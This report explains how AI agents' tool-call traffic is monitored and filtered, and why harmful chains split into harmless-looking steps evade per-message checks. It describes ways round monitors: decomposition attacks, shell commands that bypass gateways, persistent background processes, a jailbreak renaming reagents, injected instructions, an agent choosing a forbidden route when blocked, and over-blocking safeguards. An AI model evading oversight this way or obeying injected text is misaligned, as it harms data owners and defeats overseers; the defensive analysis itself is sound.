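# Scanning and logging the API traffic of AI agents

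## What an agent sends, and where it can be watched

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop to carry out a task. The model only produces text, so when the task requires an action, such as a database query or an email, it writes a structured request, known as a tool call, and other software performs the action. These calls and their replies travel between computers through application programming interfaces (APIs). An organisation can scan the messages as they pass, checking their content and perhaps stopping some, or log them for someone to read later.

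People often do not read this traffic themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They still pay attention, but instead of approving each action they step in when something looks wrong, so they depend on what they can observe.

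### The agent loop

The code around the model drives the loop. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the word harness for all code that runs between one model call and the next: it parses tool calls, runs them, assembles the next prompt and shortens the history when that grows too long. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the exchange between harness and model in five steps:

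1. The harness sends the model a list of available tools and the user's instruction.
2. The model replies with one or more tool calls, each consisting of a tool's name and its arguments.
3. The harness runs each tool.
4. The harness sends a new request with the original messages, the model's reply and the tool results.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2 until the model replies without a tool call.

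Because of step 4, most of what an agent sends is earlier history. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The median model call carried about 119,000 tokens (word fragments) of earlier history and 875 tokens of new material. A check that reads whole requests therefore reads the same text repeatedly. Reading only the new part takes far less computation, but the check then has to judge it without the earlier context.

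In the running example, which is invented, a retailer's employee tells the firm's customer-support agent to send a delivery partner the details of last week's late orders. The agent makes four tool calls.

| No. | Tool call | What happens | What goes back to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read customer records | A query runs on the retailer's customer database | Names, addresses and order numbers |
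| 2 | Write a file | The records land in a file on the machine that runs the agent | The file's name |
| 3 | Upload the file | A copy goes to the partner's cloud storage | A link to the copy |
| 4 | Send an email | The link goes to an address at the partner | A confirmation |

The agent makes five requests to the model, one before each of the four tool calls and one for the final reply to the employee. Call 1 returns the customer records, so the agent sends them to the model provider in each of the remaining four requests. Exactly the same calls could serve either a routine handover to a contractor or a theft of customer data.

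### Messages, requests, sessions and traces

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a message at turn *t* as a triple, *m*ₜ = (*s*ₜ, *r*ₜ, *c*ₜ), where *s*ₜ is the sender, *r*ₜ the receiver and *c*ₜ the content. The trace up to that turn is the ordered list (*m*₁, …, *m*ₜ). In the retailer's run, the answer to call 1 is a message from the database tool (*s*) to the agent (*r*).

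A request is one submission from the harness to the model's API, and it usually holds many messages. The fifth request in the example contains the employee's instruction, all four tool calls and all four results. A session is the set of calls that a system groups together as one run, using an identifier that somebody has to supply. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, has a draft for AI agents called *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. The draft requires a conversation identifier only "when available" and makes recording the text of messages optional, so a log can follow it and still lack both the text and the identifier needed to group calls into a session.

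The sender of a message is also harder to establish than its format suggests. Every message to the model carries a role label, but the harness puts tool results under the "user" label as well. *TraceDance* (2026) found that people wrote 74.8% of the other inputs with that label in Claude Code sessions, but only 30.8% in sessions of another agent, OpenClaw. The rest included system reminders and scheduled wake-up signals. An investigator who assumed that "user" always meant a person would attribute much of the software-written text in the OpenClaw records to people.

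In the data of Zhu and colleagues, one user instruction led to an average of 10.8 tool calls, though the median was only 2. One instruction in ten led to 30 tool calls or more, and one in a hundred to at least 113. The 99th percentile for model calls triggered by a tool result was 86, so an extreme case can approach two hundred exchanges for one instruction. Whole sessions had a median of 25 tool calls and a 99th percentile of 1,438. SyFI TraceLab's *How much work does one coding session, and one request, contain?* summarises a larger public pool from the same project, with a slightly lower average of 8.9 tool calls per instruction and a 99th percentile of 95. All of this is programming work, much of it by researchers, and a support agent may well make fewer calls. A reviewer who could comfortably read the typical run could not keep up with the longest ones, where there is most room for something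 to go wrong.

### Four points of observation

The retailer's traffic can pass through four places where someone might watch it. One of them is the gateway, a server that an organisation routes agent traffic through to check, block or record it. The table assumes a gateway between the harness and its tools.

| Point | Visible there | Not visible there |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text of every request and reply, including the history that the harness resends | Whether an ordered action took place; often, which requests belong together |
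| Gateway | Each tool call routed through it, with arguments and results | Direct connections, local files and local processes |
| Harness | The instruction, the model's replies, tool calls, results and changes to the history | What a launched program goes on to do; what the receiving service does with the data |
| Receiving service | The action as it arrived, and the account behind it | The instruction, and the agent's calls to other services |

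**The model provider** sees traffic from the most customers but sees little of any single deployment. Anthropic says it cannot reliably link independent requests to its public API into sessions, so it studied a sample of 998,481 tool calls one at a time, each with the conversation that preceded it. It could not tell whether the financial trades its model ordered went through, and it believes that many apparent data thefts in the sample were tests. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code run from start to finish, however, because it also supplies the harness. In the retailer's case, the provider would receive every customer record and the order to upload them, but it would know about the upload itself only what the harness reported back.

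Some tools run on the provider's own servers. Anthropic runs web search and code execution this way, and explains that the operation has usually finished by the time the reply reaches the customer. A gateway in front of the customer's tools receives none of this traffic, and the harness receives a record of the operation too late to prevent it.

**The gateway** is the usual place for company-wide checks, but it misses traffic that takes another route. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's action can reach its effect. A plain gateway checks only one of them, the tool call sent over the web protocol HTTP to a separate tool server. Suppose the retailer puts its database, the partner's storage and its mail system behind the gateway as such servers. The gateway then receives calls 1, 3 and 4, but not the local file in call 2. If the agent instead uploads the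 file with a shell command that opens its own connection, the gateway receives only a database query and an email containing a link.

A network rule that blocks all other outgoing connections closes that gap but leaves others open. According to Toyoda and colleagues' analysis, five of the 15 paths escape every control outside the operating system's kernel. These include background processes that outlive the call that started them and jobs that the agent leaves with the machine's scheduler. Monitoring in the kernel catches nearly every action, but its records contain no message content and include unrelated processes. Choosing where to monitor therefore involves a trade-off between coverage and detail. The test workload in *guardscope* exercised only four of the 15 paths, so the outcomes for the other 11 are based on reasoning about the designs.

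Routing also determines whether a missing log entry is meaningful. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes mandatory routing, where network policy forces traffic within a declared scope through the gateway, from best-effort routing. A missing entry is meaningful only under mandatory routing. Otherwise, activity on channels the gateway doesn't cover counts as unknown, and a gateway log that shows no upload is not evidence that the agent uploaded nothing.

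**The harness** has the fullest view of a single run, and it can also block calls. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes hooks, which are functions that the harness runs at set moments, including just before a tool runs. If a hook rejects a call, the tool doesn't run, and the model receives the rejection in place of a result. The model then typically tries another approach, which may be unmonitored, or reports that it could not proceed. For example, if a hook on the upload tool rejects call 3, the model could try the shell command next, unless the hook covers that too.

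By default, Claude Code and Codex both log each session, including the user's inputs, the tool calls and their results. Both encrypt the model's reasoning in these logs, so a reader can see what the agent did but not its full reasoning.

**The receiving service** holds the best evidence that an action happened. The partner's storage system can record that a file arrived, when, and under which account, but not why. At the customer database, call 1 looks like any other query from an authorised account. The retailer can add recording to the services it runs, but not to the partner's storage. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes this as a general obstacle: several actors hold data about an agent's conduct and do not share it.

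### Sub-agents and shortened histories

Even in the harness, someone who follows only the main conversation will miss part of the run. Agents can delegate work to sub-agents, which are other model instances with their own conversations. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a sub-agent normally starts without the parent's history and gets its task from a prompt the parent writes. It may make dozens of tool calls, but only its final message returns to the parent.

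Suppose the support agent hands calls 1 and 2 to a sub-agent. The main conversation then contains a report that a file is ready, followed by an upload and an email, but no customer record. The harness marks each of the sub-agent's messages with the identifier of the call that launched the sub-agent, so a reviewer can link the two conversations if the log keeps this field. Without it, a system that groups traffic by conversation shows two sessions with no visible connection.

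History can also disappear within one conversation. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a conversation nears the limit, the harness replaces the older messages with a summary, a step known as compaction. Zhu and colleagues found at least one compaction in 9.7% of sessions, and those sessions averaged 3.7. Of these compactions, 86.5% happened in the middle of the agent's own work, after a tool result rather than a user message.

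Anthropic warns that the summary may omit specific instructions from early in a conversation. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test suite, ConPACT, on which compaction methods kept an average of only 17% of the constraints that users had set. If the retailer's employee had begun by forbidding the agent to share home addresses, that rule could be gone by call 3. A monitor that reads only the latest request would then find an upload and no rule against it. The provider received the rule in an earlier request, but can use it only if it can link the two requests. The harness can keep the full transcript outside the prompt, and a developer can set a hook to archive it before each compaction.

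### Blocking, alerting and reconstructing

Which of these gaps matters depends on why the traffic is being watched. To block an action, a check must be on the action's path and decide before it takes effect. In the retailer's case, that means before call 3 runs, because afterwards a copy is in storage that the retailer does not control. The provider could withhold the model's reply, the harness or the gateway could refuse the call, or the storage service could reject the file. A log cannot block anything. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) similarly describes the commercial tools that record agent runs as collecting data for later inspection without influencing the agent while it works. Blocking can also halt legitimate work by mistake, and how often that happens depends on the filter's error rates.

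An alert can be based on a copy of the traffic and arrive with some delay, as long as someone has the time and authority to act on it. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. In such a case, an alert can shorten the exposure, though it cannot undo what has already happened.

Reconstruction can be slow, but it needs a complete log, with identifiers that connect the pieces, including the sub-agent's conversation and the text from before a compaction. Such a log is expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen judge that if a bank logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call of its agents, the cost of keeping and processing the data would become impractical. They recommend fuller monitoring for high-stakes deployments and less for the rest, and they point to network security, where operators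 learned to record perhaps one packet in a thousand. Such sampling can show broad patterns in traffic, but it would leave too little to reconstruct what an agent did. If a log kept each tool call with a probability of 1 in 1,000, independently of the others, it would hold all four of the retailer's calls in one run out of 10¹². An organisation that has to sample but still wants to reconstruct agents' actions must sample whole sessions, including their sub-agents, and accept that it will know nothing about the other sessions.

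## Scanning one message at a time

A per-message filter evaluates each message separately. It can check a user's instruction, a model's reply, a tool call or a tool result, at any of the four points of observation. Some filters match patterns, some are trained classifiers, and some are guard models that apply a written policy. They differ in cost and in how much of a text's meaning they take into account.

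### Patterns, classifiers and guard models

Pattern matching compares text with fixed templates, usually regular expressions, a notation for describing strings of characters. The software lists each match and its type, and can then block the message or mask the matching part. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) includes several templates for personal data and secrets. One matches US social security numbers, another matches database addresses, and a third treats any run of 13 to 16 digits as a payment card number. Matching produces no score, so there is no numerical threshold, and whoever writes the template decides how strict it is. The card template is loose enough to match a 14-digit parcel number in the retailer's records. Real card numbers end in a check digit, and testing that digit would remove about nine in ten of these accidental matches.

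A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to separate acceptable from unacceptable text. Given a message, it returns a score and sometimes a category. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for instance, describes a classifier that returns a safe or unsafe verdict and the highest-scoring policy category. Classifiers can be small because their task is narrow. *Exstill* (2026), a report on chip design, argues that a small model trained for a narrow task can match a far larger general one.

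The operator sets the threshold by running the classifier on ordinary traffic and choosing a score that few harmless messages reach. If *s*(*x*) is the score of message *x*, the threshold τ for a false-positive rate of 0.1% satisfies

P(*s*(*x*) ≥ τ | *x* is harmless) = 0.001.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for their classifiers at Anthropic to give a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. A lower threshold would catch more harmful messages but also refuse more harmless ones.

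A guard model is a language model that receives the message together with written instructions and replies with a verdict, often with reasons. The operator can change the policy by editing these instructions, whereas a classifier needs new training data. But guard models are slower, and the one in *HazardAuditor* (2026) took 3.14 seconds on average to write its analysis and verdict. Attaching a small classifier to the same network instead cut the time to about 304 milliseconds. However, the classifier recognised only 41% of safe cases as safe, compared with 88% for the full analysis. The researchers consider the fast version suitable only as a first screen.

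Anthropic also has Claude assess its own conversations for misuse. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) append a short instruction after each of Claude's replies. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger guard model flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. These figures measure agreement with another model, so the share of harmful conversations that the method catches could be higher or lower. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the system marks conversations for later review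 and does not block them.

### Aegis: checking a tool call before it runs

Yuan and colleagues built Aegis to act between the model's tool call and its execution. A small library in the harness intercepts the call, sends the tool's name and arguments to a gateway, and waits. The gateway then works through four steps:

1. **Text extraction.** The gateway collects every string in the arguments, including strings nested inside other structures, down to 32 levels and up to 10,000 strings. If it has to cut the extraction short, it treats the call as suspicious.
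2. **Risk scan.** It compares the strings with 22 patterns in seven categories. These include SQL injection (database commands smuggled into a query), path traversal (file paths that climb out of the permitted folder), prompt injection and leaks of personal data. Content outranks the tool's name, so a dangerous command cannot pass just because the tool has a harmless name.
3. **Policy check.** Each policy is a machine-readable description of the arguments a tool may receive. One example rejects any database query that contains a word such as INSERT, DELETE or DROP. As printed, it matches capitals only, although databases accept the same commands in lower case.
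4. **Decision.** A policy violation blocks the call. A high or critical risk without a violation puts it on hold for a human reviewer, and everything else runs. During a hold the agent does nothing, while the library asks for a decision every two seconds for up to five minutes.

In one of the paper's examples, a support agent tries to email a customer's social security and card numbers, and Aegis holds the call. Aegis also reports an email address as personal data, but the only address in the call is the recipient's. Every email has a recipient, so this match cannot distinguish a leak from ordinary mail.

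Another pattern matches when more than 5 kilobytes of data is sent to an external address. Whether it would catch the retailer's upload depends on what the upload tool takes as input. If the tool takes the records themselves, the pattern matches whether the upload is a routine handover or a theft. If the tool takes a file name, the scan covers only the name and the destination, so the pattern misses the upload.

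Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its authors' test suite. Three of them hid their payloads deep inside nested arguments. The extractor found the payloads at levels 9 and 20, and the one at level 50 triggered the rule for incomplete extraction. But the authors drew the suite from documented techniques, and they acknowledge that fixed patterns may miss new variants. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

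The test on harmless traffic produced 6 false positives in 500 calls, or 1.2%. All six were legitimate database queries containing the word OR, which also appears in a common form of SQL injection. An operator can make an exception for a particular tool, but this weakens that tool's protection against this form of attack.

The checks themselves take little time. Across 1,000 calls on a local installation, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of calls. A model usually takes between one and thirty seconds to reply. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) reports a median of 67.6 milliseconds for a different gate, but starting a new process for each call took up almost all of that time, and the classification itself took roughly a millisecond at most. Over a session of 200 calls, the delay would add up to about 2 seconds with Aegis and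 14 seconds with the other gate. Waiting for a person to approve a single call can take longer than either.

### What deployed classifiers cost

Anthropic has published figures for classifiers on live traffic. It calls them constitutional classifiers because it trains them on artificial examples that it generates from a "constitution", a set of written rules about permitted and forbidden content. One rule might allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making restricted chemicals.

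According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's web summary of the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, says this increase was not statistically significant. The success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, fell from 86% to 4.4%.

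The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers judged prompts and replies separately, and attackers exploited this. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how they told the model to call dangerous reagents "food flavorings" so that the reply looked harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. This classifier is not strictly a per-message filter, and it increased compute use by 50%.

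To bring the cost down, they put a cheap check in front of the expensive one. If the first check costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a share *e* of traffic, the average cost is

*C* = *c*₁ + *e* · *c*₂.

In their first such design, *c*₁ was about a third of *c*₂ and *e* was about 10%, so the average compute was about 0.43 *c*₂, 77% of it from the first stage. The next design replaced the first-stage check with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model already computes as it writes. The researchers estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. With *c*₁ close to zero and 5.5% of traffic going to the second stage, the average compute falls to roughly 0.055 *c*₂.

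The final decision gives the probe's score a weight of 0.55 and the classifier's 0.45. The combination works better than either alone, apparently because the two pick up different signals. Their scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less than the scores of two separate classifiers did.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
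| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final design adds about 1% to the computation required and refuses 87% fewer harmless queries than the original system. The 87% figure compares the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own implementation of the first design, it refused 0.073% of live queries, which makes the reduction about a third. Both intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one. The final design improves more clearly on the original in computation and resistance to attack.

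The 0.05% comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system scored queries in the background. It includes any harmful queries that the system rightly flagged, so the false-positive rate should be no higher. But these classifiers are designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not a retailer's agent emailing customer records to a stranger.

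The same approach can block far more when the developer wants a wider safety margin. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its system blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August the company rewrote the constitution to exempt harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which cut these switches by about 85% in its tests. The error rate thus depends on the written rules behind the training examples as well as on the numerical threshold.

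The version Anthropic deployed in September 2026 with Claude Fable 5.1 also guards against cyberattacks in two stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a probe that picks out anything related to cybersecurity and a trained language model that helps decide what to block. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long agent tasks, where it expects widespread abuse. It reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The rate is still higher than for Opus 5 because Anthropic again chose a wide margin.

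### Rare harm and false alarms

Even a low false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms when harmful calls are rare. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000,000 calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its filter detects 95% of harmful calls and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On an average day it flags 9.5 harmful calls and 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000 harmless ones. The share of flags that are right is

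9.5 / (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.94%.

In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-positive rate and π the share of calls that are harmful, the share of flags that are correct is *d*π / (*d*π + *f*(1 − π)). Raising the detection rate hardly helps here. Even if the filter caught all ten harmful calls, only 0.99% of its flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the filter could flag no more than about one harmless call in 105,000. At the 1.2% false-positive rate Aegis had in its test, the company would get about 12,000 false alarms a day.

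If a reviewer needs five minutes per flag, the original 1,010 flags take 84 hours, or a full working day for ten or eleven people. The reviewers would also need to know the business well enough to tell a routine handover from a theft. Srikumar and Nguyen note that computer security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones.

A second filter can reduce the number of flagged calls. If it also detects 95% of harmful calls and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless calls that the first one flagged, about 9 harmful and 10 harmless calls remain, so nearly half of the remaining flags are correct. This works only if the two filters make different mistakes, which is why the low agreement between Anthropic's probe and its classifier matters.

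### Interrupted sessions

A filter that blocks calls instead of sending them to a reviewer saves the reviewer's time, but its mistakes then fall on honest users. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a harmless call gets through with probability 0.999. If errors are independent, a harmless session of 200 calls suffers at least one interruption with probability

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

The table repeats the calculation for other session lengths and error rates. Its shortest and longest sessions are the median and 99th-percentile lengths in Zhu and colleagues' programming data. The error rates in the columns are the refusal rate of Anthropic's probe design, the rate assumed above and the Aegis result.

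| Tool calls in session | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.2% | 2.5% | 26% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 18% | 91% |
| 1,438 | 51% | 76% | over 99.9% |

However, errors are unlikely to be independent. All six false positives in the Aegis test came from the same feature of database queries, so such errors would be concentrated in agents that often write those queries. The errors of Fable 5's safeguards also clustered by subject. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent testing affected by its safeguards. With agents, a filter that reads whole requests may also flag the same passage each time the harness resends it, and a model whose call is blocked may try again with a similar one.

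When false flags cluster, they affect fewer sessions but interrupt each affected session more often. If the company's million calls come from 5,000 sessions of 200 calls each, 1,000 independent false flags would interrupt about 900 sessions, mostly once each. If the flags arrive in groups of ten, each within a single session, they would interrupt only 100 sessions, or 2%. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic expected fewer than 5% of sessions to trigger a switch to the weaker model. That figure is an average, and a biologist's sessions may trigger the switch all the time. An organisation should therefore measure the error rate separately for each kind of work its agents do before it turns on blocking.

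### Where single-message checks work well

Checking one message at a time works best when the message contains the evidence. A company can search outgoing text for the exact passwords and access keys it has issued. A long random key practically never turns up by chance, so a match is nearly always correct, even when real leaks are rare. Detecting simple disguises requires extra patterns. Aegis, for instance, also looks for file paths in which an attacker has replaced the dots with their URL encodings.

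Forbidden destinations are similarly easy to check for. The retailer can allow uploads only to its delivery partner's storage and emails only to known addresses. This rule needs no score and would stop an upload to an unknown server whatever the file contained. However, it works only if the destination appears in the arguments, and a shell command can avoid that by assembling the address as it runs.

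Plainly harmful text is harder to define, but trained classifiers handle it well within the subjects they cover. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious jailbreak of Anthropic's probe design. Text that both attackers and defenders write is harder to classify. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, filters blocked forensic requests from the defenders.

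An attacker can also split an attack across several messages that each appear harmless. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a new Anthropic service that looks for patterns across requests to detect such attacks.

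## Why a harmful chain can pass a filter that checks each message

If an employee of the retailer asks the support agent outright to steal customer data, a filter that checks each message has a good chance of catching the request. The employee could instead ask the agent to list last week's late orders, then to save the list to a file, then to upload the file. A harmful goal divided into requests that each look acceptable is a split task, which researchers usually call a decomposition attack.

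### What counts as a split task

Pramod and colleagues consider a user who has a harmful goal *h* and divides it into requests *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ. If *A* ⊨ *h* means that carrying out the requests in *A* is enough to achieve *h*, their definition is

{*q*₁, …, *q*ₖ} ⊨ *h*, and {*q*ᵢ} ⊭ *h* for every *i*.

In words, the requests together achieve the goal, and none of them does so alone. But a request that doesn't achieve the goal can still be plainly harmful. In one of the paper's example runs, the goal is to mail stolen data to an attacker. The agent drafts an email to trick people out of their passwords at message 14 and mails the stolen data at message 68.

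Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, use a stricter definition. They include a task in their test set only if a filter that saw each request alone should allow every request, the service refuses the goal when asked for it directly, and the attacker cannot reach the goal without the service. The argument against per-message filters depends on the first condition, which real attacks do not always meet.

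### What a filter without memory has to allow

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues made an early version of the argument in *LLM Censorship* (2023). They describe a filter by the set *P* of texts it permits. The filter passes any text in *P* unchanged and replaces any other text with a permitted one, such as a refusal. This guarantees that every text that comes through is in *P*, but it guarantees nothing about what someone can build from several of them.

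Applied to an agent's messages, the argument has two premises:

1. The filter decides on each message from that message alone.
2. Every step of the harmful chain also occurs in work that the filter must allow.

By premise 1, the filter passes a sequence (*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ) exactly when every *m*ᵢ is in *P*. It therefore passes every sequence of permitted messages, whatever their order or repetition. By premise 2, every step of the harmful chain is in *P*, so the filter passes the chain.

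A classifier that drew the boundary of *P* more accurately would still pass the chain, because each step stays inside *P* as long as legitimate users need it. Sun and colleagues likewise conclude that better classification of the current request cannot resolve the ambiguity.

Filters make mistakes, and one could stop the chain by luck. Suppose a filter wrongly stops each of the retailer's four calls in 0.1% of routine handovers. If a theft consists of the same four calls, the filter stops it at most 0.4% of the time, as often as it stops a handover. To stop half of the thefts, it would have to stop half of the handovers too. A flag on such a run is also not evidence of theft, because theft is no more likely in a flagged run than in an unflagged one.

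### The retailer's four calls

If the retailer's upload tool takes a file name rather than the file's contents, each of the four calls has an everyday use and doesn't contain the facts that would make it suspicious.

| Tool call | Everyday work that needs it | What the call leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read customer records | Answering customers about late orders | What will happen to the records afterwards |
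| 2. Write a file | Preparing any report | Whether anyone may take the file out of the company |
| 3. Upload the file | Sending the partner a delivery timetable | What the file contains |
| 4. Email the link | Telling the partner that a timetable is ready | What the link leads to |

A check that also uses earlier calls may do better, depending on the retailer's rules. Suppose the retailer shares timetables with the partner but never customer records. Each call still occurs in permitted work, but calls 1 and 3 never occur together. A check that connected the upload with the earlier query could stop the theft.

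Now suppose that the retailer does hand customer records to the partner, and an employee orders the same transfer for an accomplice who works there. The four calls and their order are the same as in a legitimate handover. Reading the whole sequence does not help, because the only difference is whether someone with the authority to approve the transfer did so. In their paper on *AGATE*, a system that checks agents' tool calls, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a defence needs to establish who authorised an action as well as where its data came from. Permission to read a value does not include permission to send it elsewhere, and a document that claims to contain an approval does not authorise anything.

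### Scanners that read the whole request

Because the harness resends the conversation with each request, a scanner at the model provider may well see more than one message. In the retailer's run, the third request contains the employee's instruction and the first two calls with their results, and the model's reply contains the upload call. A scanner that reads both sees the query, the file and the upload call before the upload runs, so Premise 1 does not hold for it. A scanner that reads only requests does not see the upload call until the fourth request, when the copy is already in the partner's storage.

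The harness resends the conversation history only to the model, so a gateway between the harness and the tools receives the upload call without the query that preceded it, unless the gateway keeps its own record. The history may also be inaccurate. According to Anthropic's *Messages examples*, earlier turns need not have come from the model, because developers may write them themselves. A scanner therefore checks the conversation as the caller presents it, which may not match what happened.

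The same problem arises when a user spreads the steps over separate conversations, because a scanner that judges each request alone lets through every combination of permitted requests. Glukhov and colleagues did not analyse filters that combine several sources of information, but they expected such filters to remain vulnerable to this kind of attack.

They also point out a practical obstacle for the attacker, who must know which parts to ask for and how to combine them. A chatbot that will write any letter of the alphabet gives away no secrets, because the user would need to know the secret already to put the letters in order. Agents weaken this obstacle because a tool may combine permitted outputs into a forbidden result without the user's help, as Glukhov and colleagues observe. The results of an agent's actions also remain in files and databases, where a later conversation can use them.

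### Steps that give themselves away

Premise 2 requires every step to look like ordinary work, but many real attacks include at least one step that doesn't. The fraudulent email in Pramod and colleagues' example is evidence of wrongdoing whatever comes after it. Across their harmful runs, even a monitor that read only the agent's current message did far better than chance.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested what happens when someone designs the steps to look harmless. They wrote 253 harmful office tasks, such as falsifying an audit log or changing an invoice, and had a language model split each into an average of six steps. Three guard models checked each step without seeing the other steps, and labelled about 97% of the steps benign. That leaves an average of about 0.18 flagged steps per task (3% of six), so a single guard would have flagged something in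 at most about 18% of the tasks.

The researchers then gave seven agents the tasks, first whole and then split into steps. They cleared the conversation between steps, so each agent judged one step at a time, much as a per-message filter does. Six agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, behaved similarly. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, had refused far fewer harmful tasks to begin with.

| | Whole task | Split task |
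|---|---|---|
| Refused, six agents | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Fully completed, six agents | at most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
| Refused, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Fully completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

A split task counted as refused if the agent declined even one of its steps, so the refusal rate for individual steps was even lower. Between 68% and 97% of the failures on split tasks happened because the agent could not operate the software.

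Kothamasu and colleagues built the steps to look benign, so their results show what happens when premise 2 holds or nearly holds, but not how often attackers can achieve this. Sun and colleagues collected 11,393 harmless requests for the operations that their 91 harmful tasks need. This is good evidence that such tasks exist, but not of how common they are, because the researchers selected the tasks for this property.

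An attacker may also be able to keep the suspicious steps away from the filter. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that an attacker can achieve more by dividing a harmful task among several models than by using any one of them. The attacker gives the difficult but harmless parts to a capable, well-guarded model and the easy but openly harmful parts to a weaker model without such safeguards. The provider of the capable model then receives only requests that satisfy premise 2. Jones and colleagues conclude that testing each model for misuse in isolation is inadequate.

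### Forbidding legitimate work

Premise 2 also requires the filter to allow the work in question, but that is partly the operator's choice. The retailer could forbid its agent to upload any files and have employees send the timetables themselves. A per-message filter could enforce this rule, and it would stop the theft at call 3 whatever had happened earlier. The operator can break a chain by forbidding a single step, provided that the chain can't work without it. If the agent can attach a file to an email instead, the retailer has to forbid that too.

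How much useful work such rules prevent depends on the job. Zhang and colleagues tested AGATE on eleven harmless file-processing scenarios, and it denied at least one action in six of them. Eleven scenarios are too few for a reliable rate, but they show how easily a strict rule interferes with ordinary work. AGATE tracks where data came from, and a filter without that information would probably have to forbid even more to stop the same leaks.

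Glukhov and colleagues consider the extreme case of a model that accepts only inputs from a fixed list and returns only approved outputs. In principle, the provider could then check every possible combination in advance. They note that there could be too many combinations for this to be practical, and that the model would amount to a large lookup table. Few people would deploy such an agent, but a short list of permitted actions may be enough for a narrow job. For example, an agent that only reports the status of a parcel doesn't need an upload tool or access to the full customer list.

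### Four causes of a miss

Splitting a task across messages is only one way a harmful chain can get past a per-message filter. The same four tool calls can do damage for different reasons, some of which don't involve an attacker.

| Cause | Who intends the harm | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal split by the user | The user | An employee obtains the records in stages in order to sell them |
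| Injected instruction | Someone who wrote text that the agent reads | A note in a customer record tells the agent to send the file to a stranger |
| Assigned goal, unapproved means | Nobody | The partner's storage rejects the file, so the agent sends it by a route that the employee had ruled out |
| Harmless steps with a harmful sum | Nobody | The agent sends order numbers with addresses on Monday and order numbers with names on Tuesday, which together identify the customers |

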